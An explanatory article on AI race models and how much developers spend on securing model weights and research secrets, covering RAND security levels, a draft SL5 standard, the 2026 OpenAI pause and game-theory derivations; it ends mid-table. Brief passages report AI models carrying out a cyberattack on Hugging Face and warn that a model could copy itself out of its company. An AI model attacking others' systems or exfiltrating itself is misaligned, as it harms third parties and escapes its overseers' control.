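# AI race models and how much developers spend on security

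## What is a race model, and what does security mean in one?

A race model is a small mathematical game in which several AI developers compete to finish first, and each chooses how much speed to give up for precautions. The first to finish takes most of the reward. Researchers use such models to study when competition pushes developers to skimp on precautions. Security is one of these precautions. It means protecting an AI model and the research behind it from theft, and it takes staff, money and time that the developer could otherwise put into its next model.

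Three quantities matter most in what follows: the number of competitors, the lead (how far the first developer's capability exceeds the second's) and the reward for winning. It isn't obvious whether increasing any of them raises or lowers spending on security. For instance, a developer far ahead of its rivals can slow down for security and still stay ahead, and it has the model most worth stealing. But if it expects to win anyway, it may see little reason to spend more on security.

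### A game between two labs

In mathematics, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone chooses. For example, two AI labs, A and B, might race for a prize worth 10. Each picks one of two policies, "Secure" or "Fast", without seeing what the other picks. A secure lab spends effort on defending its model against theft, while a fast lab puts the same effort into finishing sooner. The numbers are made up for illustration.

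If both labs pick the same policy, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 on average. If one goes fast while the other is secure, the fast lab wins eight times in ten. Going fast also leaves a lab's model exposed, so a fast lab loses 2 on average to theft, while a secure lab loses nothing. That gives the following payoffs, with A's first and B's second.

| | B is secure | B is fast |
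|---|---|---|
| A is secure | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| A is fast | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B is secure, A gets 5 from being secure and 6 from going fast, so fast is A's best response. If B is fast, A gets 2 from being secure and 3 from going fast, so fast is still A's best response. B faces the same payoffs, so fast is also B's best response to either choice by A.

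An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. This game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both labs go fast and each gets 3. Each would get 5 if both were secure, but a lab that switches to secure while its rival stays fast drops from 3 to 2. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. A common rule, meaning one that binds both labs at the same time, would solve it.

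This result depends on the numbers. Going fast raises a lab's chance of winning by 30 percentage points whatever its rival does, which is worth 3 when the prize is 10, while the expected loss from theft is only 2. If that loss were 4, being secure would be the best response to either choice, and the only equilibrium would have both labs secure, even without a rule requiring it. So racing produces weak security when a lab expects to gain more from speed than it loses from theft, counting only its own losses. If a stolen model mostly harms others, the lab may count a loss of 2 when the total damage is 20.

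*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) describes the real situation in similar terms. Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, before running the nonprofit Palisade Research. Ladish thinks companies' incentives to protect something as valuable as model weights may be enough to produce moderate security, but not the highest standard, because companies that spend heavily on that standard put themselves at a disadvantage against those that don't. This is an informed judgement about incentives, made without a formal model.

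Real developers have more than two policies to choose from, so race models often let each developer set its precautions anywhere from 0 to 1. When the precaution is security, this number is the developer's protection, written *s*. At 0 the developer has no protection, and at 1 theft is impossible.

### What developers protect, and from whom

The most obvious target is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model outside the developer's control. The developer still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft. Safety training offers little protection once someone else has the file. Ladish's group spent a few hundred dollars removing the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published.

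Access to a model is less valuable to a thief than a copy of its weights, because the developer can cancel an access key but has no comparable way to recall a copied file. In April 2026, workers at data-labelling contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had not released to the general public. Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and no one had accessed the weights.

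Developers also have research secrets, which are the techniques and design know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, explains why these are harder to contain than weights. Each secret exists in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads at once, and some can be passed on in a short conversation or picked up from a glance at a screen. The study identifies 44 ways to get at them. Its main remedy is compartmentalization, in which staff learn only what their own work requires and few people ever see a complete idea. This is awkward for a research organisation, where people normally make progress by talking to each other.

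The possible thieves vary widely in skill. At the lower end are criminals and loose groups of hackers. Ladish gives the example of Lapsus$, which in 2022 took source code from the chipmaker Nvidia, along with the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. The group first got in by tricking people, without advanced hacking tools. AI may be making hacking easier for small teams like this. In September 2026, CBS News's *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) notes that they did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, so it was a test of the defences and not a theft.

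States have far more to spend, and they can wait. According to Ladish, China obtained many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter by first breaking into the less secure of its many contractors and moving on from there. States can also work through insiders. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic said that people using false identities had been applying for its jobs. Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. An insider may therefore be working for a state or a rival, willingly or not, and the usual defences against outsiders do little to stop someone who already has access.

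Rivals matter most in a race model because a rival that steals also moves up in the race. The best documented way that rivals copy a model is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without taking the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation and weight theft require different defences, but Anthropic expects that stealing the weights will become comparatively more attractive as it closes off distillation and similar routes.

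### RAND's five security levels

Most people in the field use a scale from RAND to describe how well a developer guards its model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines its five security levels, SL1 to SL5. At each successive level, the defences should probably be able to stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | What the defences should probably stop |
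|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and random attacks by individuals |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks, such as ransomware and mass phishing emails |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level attackers |
| SL5 | Most of the operations to which the very best of those attackers give top priority |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 is partly how badly the attacker wants the model. Ladish gives the example of a company that is number 400 on China's list of targets. SL4 might be enough for that company, but probably not for a leading AI developer, which can expect to be near the top of the list. RAND's later study of research secrets has a separate, matching five-level scale, so a developer could in principle score well on protecting its weights but badly on protecting its ideas.

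There is no formula for converting these levels into the protection *s* in a race model. Each level is defined by a class of attacker, while *s* has to account for every thief who might actually try. A developer at SL3 could have an *s* close to 1 if only criminal gangs were interested in it, and a much lower *s* once a major state took an interest, even if its defences hadn't changed.

The latest public assessment came on December 4, 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Another former official, Anne Neuberger,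 saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks and what they spend on security.

The exact rating is uncertain, because Reuters could not verify the report independently and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 supports a similar conclusion. In it, the company describes its safeguards as designed to protect against cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no leading developer meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses in such a report, so the admission is probably better evidence than the anonymous ratings.

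Earlier estimates are similar. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most labs were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, places the leading companies broadly at SL3 and notes that some have adopted individual measures from the SL4 list. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run on some of its systems. Different people made these estimates from different information, so comparing them doesn't show how much security improved in between. None of the estimates puts a developer at SL4 overall, and *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5, which would require costly changes to how developers work.

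### From accidents to theft

Most race models are about accidents. In the best-known one, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the danger is that the winning team has skimped on safety and its AI causes a disaster. Few published models deal with theft directly.

Model theft and model misbehaviour have different causes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Misbehaviour by a model is a malfunction. Theft is something that people do to a developer, and it leads mostly to malicious use, even if the model works exactly as intended. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a clear case of misbehaviour. In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face detected a cyberattack on its systems, and OpenAI then disclosed that its own models, which no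 outsider had stolen, had carried it out.

The distinction between theft and accidents is not always clear. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model running inside a company could try to copy itself out, which would make it an insider threat. Some controls, such as limits on how much data can leave a network, help against both thieves and misbehaving models. Theft still differs from an accident because a thief looks for the least protected developer and changes approach when a defence holds, and because theft can give the model to a competitor.

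Replacing "safety" with "security" in a race model is therefore an interpretation, and each result needs testing before anyone relies on it. The interpretation is plausible when security slows a developer down, a theft would destroy much of what the winner hoped to gain, and a developer's risk depends mainly on its own defences. The last condition looks doubtful for research secrets. If two developers have found the same training method, a spy needs to get into only one of them, and the more careful developer loses its secret anyway.

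## How much speed does security cost?

In race models, protection slows a developer down. If it didn't, a lab that stood to lose anything from theft would have no reason to skip it, and competition wouldn't affect that choice. The basic race model has a parameter, μ, for the size of the slowdown. When μ is large, skill decides the race more than skipped precautions do, as it would if security slowed developers only a little.

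Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much slower a whole lab becomes when it moves up a security level. The best evidence is a draft standard for the highest level, a pause at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and estimates by people who work on the problem.

Security can take money, compute (the processing power of AI chips) or calendar time. A lab with billions of dollars can hire more guards and security engineers without slowing its research. Compute is harder to replace, because a chip that runs a monitoring program isn't training a model, and a lab can't always get more chips at short notice. Lost calendar time directly sets a lab back in a race. The table gives a judgement of which of the three matters most for each kind of measure.

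| Measure | Main cost | Does it slow a well-funded lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer staff with access to the newest models | Calendar time | Yes |
| Approvals before experiments | Calendar time | Yes, though more reviewers help |
| Isolated networks | Calendar time, sometimes compute | Yes |
| Limits on outside software | Money, then some calendar time | Somewhat |
| Monitoring | Compute | Yes, while chips are scarce |
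| Secure buildings and hardware | Money | Only if the lab orders them late |

### What the draft SL5 standard requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed description of very strong security. It is a preliminary, voluntary standard from the SL5 Task Force, dated March 2026 and posted online in May. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the contributors. The standard is meant to defend against a state operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

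The design has an outer network containing smaller areas called weight enclaves, which hold the weights of the most capable models. The outer network can link several sites but is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other external network. Each enclave stays within one facility and runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so that copying out the weights would take too long even if every other defence failed.

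The rooms also have no wireless devices and normally no windows, and shielding stops equipment from leaking radio signals. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

This first version focuses on measures that take years to prepare. Chip companies have to include some of the security features before they finalise a chip's design, so a lab must ask for them well before it can buy the chip. Shielded buildings and staff vetting also take a long time to set up. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it expects that labs won't be able to add these measures quickly if they wait until the need is urgent.

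Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the loss of productivity in their draft, but they do try to limit it. Researchers can test new ideas quickly in the outer network, where AI models can also write and run experiments in confined environments without a full human review of the code. Thiergart and colleagues are less sure about training a single model across several sites, which may not be feasible if the lab has to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks. They ask readers for solutions.

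### How the restrictions slow research

Of the ways security slows developers, restricting access is probably the hardest to avoid. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the task force's two leaders, warned that the extreme compartmentalization of American government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Government clearances would also take too long, and many of the companies' technical staff aren't American citizens. Thiergart proposes adapting government methods where possible and inventing new ones elsewhere.

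The cuts in access could be very large. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, expected about 2,000 employees at the leading American company to have access to important recent research secrets through 2026. In the scenario, this number falls to 200 during 2027 and then to about 100. The company is fictional, but the forecasts show how far a lab might have to depart from normal practice. Extra money does little to recover the lost speed, because work slows when people no longer hear each other's ideas, and each new hire with access could leak secrets.

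Approvals slow the cycle of trying something, looking at the result and trying again. The draft standard bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher there can't type a command and immediately see what the model does. If an experiment takes two days and its approval takes another day, a team that needs each result before it can plan the next experiment will complete a third fewer experiments. The lab can hire more reviewers or run several experiments in parallel, but neither removes the wait altogether.

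The effect of a limit on outgoing data depends on how the lab uses the model. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the lab wants stealing them over the network to take at least two months. Total data leaving the enclave must then stay below about 390 kilobytes per second. At roughly four bytes per token (a word or part of one), that allows nearly 100,000 tokens per second, enough for about 2,000 AI agents writing 50 tokens per second each. Those agents could do a lot of internal research, but the limit is far too low for a popular public chatbot.

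So a strict limit may hurt sales more than research. Thiergart asked whether a lab at SL5 could keep serving a model's answers at all. The draft standard is mainly for labs close to automating their own research, when their best models may be worth more for internal work than for sale. But if a lab still needs revenue from customers to pay for its next model, the limit first reduces that revenue and later slows the lab's development.

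An air gap has other drawbacks. Datasets from outside have to wait in a separate area until automated screening clears them, and people review what the screening flags. Outside software needs similar checks, and AI researchers use a lot of it. A lab can pay engineers to vet these programs or write replacements. But new internal tools have had fewer users to find their bugs, so they can introduce security weaknesses.

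### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI slowed model development after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On August 18, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. At the time of the report, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many workloads involving Astra, a model it had not yet released, were waiting to move to more secure systems.

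OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, the company's head of alignment, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

Two weeks therefore understates the delay to the training runs that OpenAI stopped or postponed. If the delay had ended after two weeks, the figure would probably have overstated the delay to the lab as a whole, because other research continued. OpenAI also had some reason to emphasize its sacrifice, because its own models had attacked another company a few weeks earlier.

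The pause is only indirect evidence about security against theft, because OpenAI was trying to contain its own models. But it isolated risky workloads from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges, all of which would also hinder a thief. The delays give some idea of how much such measures slow a lab down when it has to add them in a hurry.

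OpenAI also estimates the overhead of monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and says this varies a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens during reinforcement learning as well as when customers use the model. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

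The 20% is extra compute for monitored inference only, not a share of all the company's compute. Suppose a lab has a fixed number of chips. If all its useful work were monitored inference, it would have 1/1.2, or about 83%, of its compute left for that work. If only half were, it would have about 91% left. The loss of speed could be smaller still, because research also depends on people and ideas. If research speed grew with the square root of compute, for example, the lab would be about 9% slower in the first case and 5% slower in the second. That would be a noticeable handicap in a close race, but a lab with a solid lead could accept it.

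Monitoring can also delay development. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's teams then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately. Frequent false alarms could therefore cause substantial delays. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that deciding to contain a problem is harder when it means losing valuable compute time. It also warns that monitoring methods from ordinary company networks may not be able to handle the volume of data in AI systems.

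### The last levels are the most expensive

Moderate security doesn't seem to have slowed development very much. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, a stronger set of protections aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a first version of limits on outgoing data. The company adopted them before it had established that the model needed them. It would be unlikely to do that if the controls slowed it down a great deal, although it didn't publish how much staff time they took or how much delay they caused.

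Protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, by contrast, could slow development a great deal. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's revised safety policy, gives his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that, within two years, their models would reach capabilities that called for this protection under the old policy. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing AI development, "potentially for years", or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

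Karnofsky was arguing for a policy without those commitments, so he had a motive to emphasise their drawbacks. But AI Lab Watch, a blog that criticises the companies' security plans as very inadequate, also expects SL5 to be very costly, mainly because it would slow development. It bases this on security specialists' impressions, gathered in conversation, and gives no percentage.

The evidence suggests that costs rise steeply towards the top of the scale. The basic race model assumes instead that each additional unit of protection slows a lab by the same amount. If the real loss of speed also rises steeply at high levels of *s*, labs could adopt a fair amount of protection even in a hard race and still refuse the last part. This would fit the leading companies' current position around SL3.

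### Security slows safety research too

Much safety research needs the newest and most capable models. Researchers test how a model behaves, look for ways around its safeguards, or study its internal workings. Studying a model's internals requires direct access to the weights, so under the draft standard it has to be done inside a weight enclave, where the rules on code and access are strictest, while some work on making models more capable can be done in the outer network.

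A lab can limit the disruption by choosing which teams' work to restore first. When OpenAI moved its Astra workloads to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. This spares safety research the longest waits, but slower procedures can still hold it back after the move.

A lab could raise its protection against theft and, by slowing its safety researchers, raise the risk of an accident, which complicates any model that uses a single number for precautions. Better security could also lower the risk of an accident. AI Lab Watch argues that a developer whose models are easy to steal can't give safety much priority without being overtaken, so better security might leave more time for safety work. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much of the delay from security falls on safety researchers.

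### Reasons to expect a smaller cost

Good design may avoid some of the delay. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation on work at RAND, concluded that designers can balance conflicting demands for security and usability. They describe a data centre designed like a factory, with fixed software, no networking, controlled physical deliveries and very few people on site. They saw limited benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre. This was a design exercise, so it doesn't show how productive researchers would be in such a building. The approach is also mainly useful to labs that haven't built their data centres yet.

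Anthropic found that limiting outgoing data had an unexpected benefit. It had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which made it better at detecting and responding to attacks. Karnofsky thinks the limits were "a pretty good bet", but worries that the attention they received led the company to neglect many small, unglamorous security improvements.

AI could reduce how much security slows developers down. Dean expects automated research to make it easier for a lab to isolate its staff, since fewer people would need to see everything. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. AI Lab Watch concludes that companies should therefore concentrate now on work that AI won't speed up much, and on work that makes later automation possible. But automation could also make security restrictions slow research more. If AI agents can produce thousands of experiments a day, human approval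 becomes a tighter bottleneck than it is for a few hundred researchers.

Security can also save time by preventing incidents. Before July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all its training runs and other work in which models used tools. Earlier investment might have shortened the pause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller interruption that summer. The company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding monitoring and other safeguards.

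If a lab has a 50% chance each year of an incident that stops its work for two weeks, preventing that incident saves one week a year on average. On grounds of speed alone, the lab should therefore accept a permanent slowdown of up to about 2%. If the incident would stop work for eight weeks, the figure rises to about 8%. This is a good argument for controls that slow work only a little, and perhaps for monitoring, but it can't justify anything like a pause of several years. The lab would have to care about the harm from theft, as well as its own schedule, to justify protection on that scale.

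### Protection has to be ordered before the race is clear

In a simple race model, each developer chooses its protection once and the choice takes effect immediately. In practice, the highest level of protection takes at least two steps. A lab first prepares by ordering hardware, constructing buildings and vetting staff, and later decides whether to switch to the secure way of working. The SL5 Task Force aims to make that switch possible within three to six months of a decision, but the preparation has to start years earlier.

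Estimates of the total time vary. AI Lab Watch thinks finishing the work in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. Dean forecasts that moving from level 3 to level 5 in protecting weights would take about 12 months, with top-priority help from the government and very capable AI. Both times are long compared with the leads developers might have. In Dean's scenario, for example, the leading American company is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival.

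A lab must therefore pay for preparation before it knows how close the race will be. Suppose preparing costs 1 today. If the lab later has a comfortable lead, switching on the protection is worth 4 to it, after subtracting what it loses by slowing down. If the race is close, the lab leaves the protection off and has wasted its 1. Preparing is worthwhile only if the chance of a comfortable lead is greater than 25%.

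Now suppose the lab puts that chance at 20%, so it doesn't prepare. Two years later it is far ahead after all and would give up some speed for security, but it has no security measures ready to use. A model with one immediate choice would predict strong protection here, because its prediction depends only on the actual lead. When security measures take a long time to put in place, protection depends on the lead the developer expected when it had to place its orders.

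Conversely, a lab may prepare properly and then find a rival close behind when the time comes to switch. The money spent on preparation is already gone, so the decision depends only on what the lab would gain or lose by switching now. If the switch stopped research for three to six months, it would use up half or all of a six-month lead. If research could continue during the move, the lab would lose much less of its lead, which makes a smooth transition almost as important as the final design.

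Preparation mostly costs money, so a rich lab can do much of it without falling behind, while the switch slows the lab down. Preparation is therefore more realistic to ask of a lab in a close race. The SL5 team is already building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading labs, with 2028 as the target, according to the research programme MATS's page on a member of the team. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed that the White House coordinate a national effort over two to three years to give labs the option of SL5.

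A rule that binds every lab faces the same delay. In the game between two labs, such a rule led immediately to the better outcome. But if a government required SL5 tomorrow, no lab could comply quickly, and the government would have to either stop the labs' most advanced work or wait for the buildings and chips. The rule could work much faster if the labs had already prepared, even if none had been willing to switch first.

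## How does the basic race model set the level of protection?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how many precautions developers would take in a race to build the first very powerful AI. The paper appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, and researchers still build on it. For example, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call it foundational and draw on it for their own model of competition between states.

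Armstrong and colleagues modeled accidents. Their model can also describe security if the precaution is protection against theft and the disaster is a theft that destroys everything the winner hoped to gain. The formulas stay the same, but the published results are about safety, and the paper makes no claims about theft.

### The rules of the race

The model has *n* developers, each with a capability *c*, its skill at building AI. Each capability is drawn independently at random from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely. Each developer then chooses its protection *s*, from 0 to 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the developer with the highest score finishes first.

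The winner's project succeeds with probability *s*, which depends on the winner's protection, and a theft ruins it with probability 1 − *s*. The payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome | Winner gets | Each other developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's project succeeds | 1 | 1 − *e* |
| A theft ruins the project | 0 | 0 |

*e* stands for enmity, which is how much worse a developer considers a rival's success than its own. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of a developer with an *e* of 0.4, which regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster. When *e* is 1, it regards the two as equally bad.

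The baseline used here has two developers (*n* = 2), μ = 1 and *e* = 1. These values make the race harsh, because the loser gets nothing and full protection slows a developer by as much as the whole difference in capability between the most and the least capable developer. A developer with a capability of 0.9 that chose full protection would score −0.1 and lose to a developer with no capability and no protection, which would score 0.

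*Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to a later book by Bostrom, explains why developers in such a race choose any protection at all. The winner benefits from its own precautions, because a win is worth nothing if disaster follows. If precautions didn't benefit the developer taking them, nobody would take them, even without competition. At the baseline, a developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its protection, so with no protection the payoff is zero, whatever its chance of winning.

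Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for its equilibrium three times, because the answer depends on what the developers know about capabilities.

### When nobody knows any capabilities

Suppose developers don't know their rivals' capabilities or even their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew what staff and resources they had but not how hard AI would be to develop or which methods would work.

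The developers are identical, so they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, suppose one developer cuts its protection by a tiny amount, ε.

The cut raises the developer's score by ε, so the developer wins any race that it would have lost by less than ε. Its capability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length μ, so the chance of such a narrow loss is ε/μ, whatever the best rival's score is. Turning a loss into a win raises the developer's expected payoff from (1 − *e*)*s* to *s*, a gain of *se*. The benefit of the cut is therefore ε × *se*/μ.

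The loss comes from the races the developer would have won anyway. It wins with probability 1/*n*, and its project is now less likely to succeed by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

If the benefit were larger than the cost, every developer would cut its protection. If it were smaller, every developer would add more. In equilibrium the two are equal:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, developers choose full protection. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). At the baseline, both developers choose a protection level of 1/2, and a theft ruins the winner half the time.

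If both developers choose a protection level of 0.5, neither gains by changing its protection alone. At 0.5, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If one cuts its protection to 0.4, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, but its expected payoff falls to 0.4 × 0.595, or about 0.238. If it instead raises its protection to 0.6, its chance of winning falls to 40.5% and its expected payoff falls to about 0.243.

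Both developers would do better with full protection. Each would still win half the time and would expect 0.5, twice as much as in equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers might end up at the lower level anyway because each reduces its precautions a little, then a little more as the others do the same. They give no figures for this process, but these can be calculated from the baseline. If one developer has full protection, the other's best response is about 0.82, which lets it win two races in three and expect 0.54. The best response to 0.82 is about 0.70. The next steps are about 0.62 and 0.57, and the cuts get smaller as protection approaches 0.5.

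### When each developer knows only its own capability

Now suppose each developer knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, consider this more realistic because states usually guard such secrets closely. Each developer can adjust its protection to its capability, so the solution is a rule, *s*(*x*), instead of a single number.

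A more capable developer must have a higher score, even after subtracting its protection. Otherwise, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, a developer could improve its chances by destroying part of its own capability. The most capable developer therefore always wins. A developer with capability *x* wins if all its *n* − 1 rivals have less, which happens with probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose again that a developer cuts its protection by ε. It can now overtake rivals that are slightly more capable than itself. How much more capable depends on how quickly scores rise with capability. If *s*′ is the rate at which protection rises with capability, scores rise at the rate 1 − *s*′, so a cut of ε is worth as much as an extra ε/(1 − *s*′) of capability. That raises the chance of winning by

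ε × (*n* − 1)*x*ⁿ⁻² / ((1 − *s*′)μⁿ⁻¹)

Each additional win is worth *se*, as before. The cost is ε times the chance that the developer would have won anyway, or ε × (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the benefit equal to the cost and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

*se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′)

A rule in which protection is a fixed fraction *k* of capability solves this equation. Putting *s* = *kx* and *s*′ = *k* into it gives *ke*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*, and so *k* = 1/(*en* − *e* + 1). The rule is therefore

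*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1

At the baseline, each developer's protection is half its capability. One with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.45, and one with 0.2 chooses 0.1. A shorter derivation of this result works for the baseline alone. A rival that follows the rule and has capability *y* scores *y*/2. A developer with capability *x* and protection *s* beats it when *y* is less than 2(*x* − *s*), and the chance of that is also 2(*x* − *s*). The developer's expected payoff is therefore 2*s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest when *s* is half of *x*.

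Weak developers take the biggest risks. A capable developer will probably win anyway, so cutting protection would mostly endanger a prize it already expects. A weak developer seldom wins, so it has little to lose, and it needs the extra speed to have much of a chance.

The probability of disaster depends on the protection chosen by the winner, the more capable of the two developers. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average, so the winner's protection averages half that, or 1/3, and the probability of disaster is 2/3. The general formula is 1 − μ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), as long as μ is small enough that no developer reaches full protection.

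### When everyone knows everyone's capability

If all capabilities are public, the leader knows its exact lead, Δ, over the second developer, the laggard. The leader wants as much protection as it can have without losing the race, so it must work out when the laggard would try to overtake it.

Suppose the leader chooses protection *s*. The laggard has Δ less capability, so it needs Δ less protection to reach the same score. To overtake, its protection has to be slightly below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its expected payoff is just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

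*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader should therefore choose *s* = Δ/*e*, or full protection if its lead is at least as large as *e*. Any more protection would let the laggard overtake it, while any less would raise the risk of theft for no benefit, since the leader would win anyway. The leader can ignore developers further back, because they would have to give up even more protection than the laggard to win.

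For example, suppose that at the baseline the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the laggard 0.5. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a protection of 0.3 and scores 0.5. If it tried 0.4 instead, its score would fall to 0.4. The laggard could then win with a protection of just under 0.1, and an expected payoff of nearly 0.1 is better than the zero it gets from losing. (If *e* were 0.5, the leader could afford a protection of 0.6, because the laggard would mind losing less.)

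Armstrong and colleagues explain the laggard's decision in only two sentences and don't give the laggard's level of protection. Emery-Xu and colleagues provide it using a more general model, in which a higher score makes a developer more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. As the link between score and victory tightens, the leader's protection approaches Δ/*e* and the laggard's approaches (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*. At those levels the two have equal scores, and the leader wins the tie. The leader can't safely add any protection, because the laggard would then have the higher score and win.

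At the baseline, (1 − *e*)Δ/*e* is zero, so the laggard has no protection. That doesn't directly affect the probability of disaster, because the laggard loses. The average lead between two developers is 1/3 when μ is 1, so the leader's protection also averages 1/3 and the probability of disaster is 2/3. In general, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), as long as μ is no larger than *e*. When μ is larger, some leads are big enough for full protection, and the formula needs an extra term.

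| What developers know | Protection chosen (maximum 1) | Probability of disaster at the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(*en*) | 1/2 |
| Only their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 2/3 |
| Everyone's | Leader: Δ/*e* | 2/3 |

The last two probabilities are equal only because of the numbers chosen for the baseline. With private information, races are dangerous when both developers are weak, whereas with public information they are dangerous when the developers' capabilities are close, even if both are high.

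### What μ means for security

The model measures capability in units of the speed a developer gives up for full protection. So μ is the spread of capability among developers divided by that loss of speed. Bova and colleagues similarly describe μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If better engineering halves the speed lost to full protection, μ doubles.

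When μ is large, a developer gains little by skipping protection, so everyone protects more. Armstrong and colleagues found that a higher μ lowers the risk whatever the developers know. When μ is close to zero, they found that the only equilibrium is for developers to take no precautions. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for two developers with *e* = 1.

| μ | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
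|---|---|---|---|
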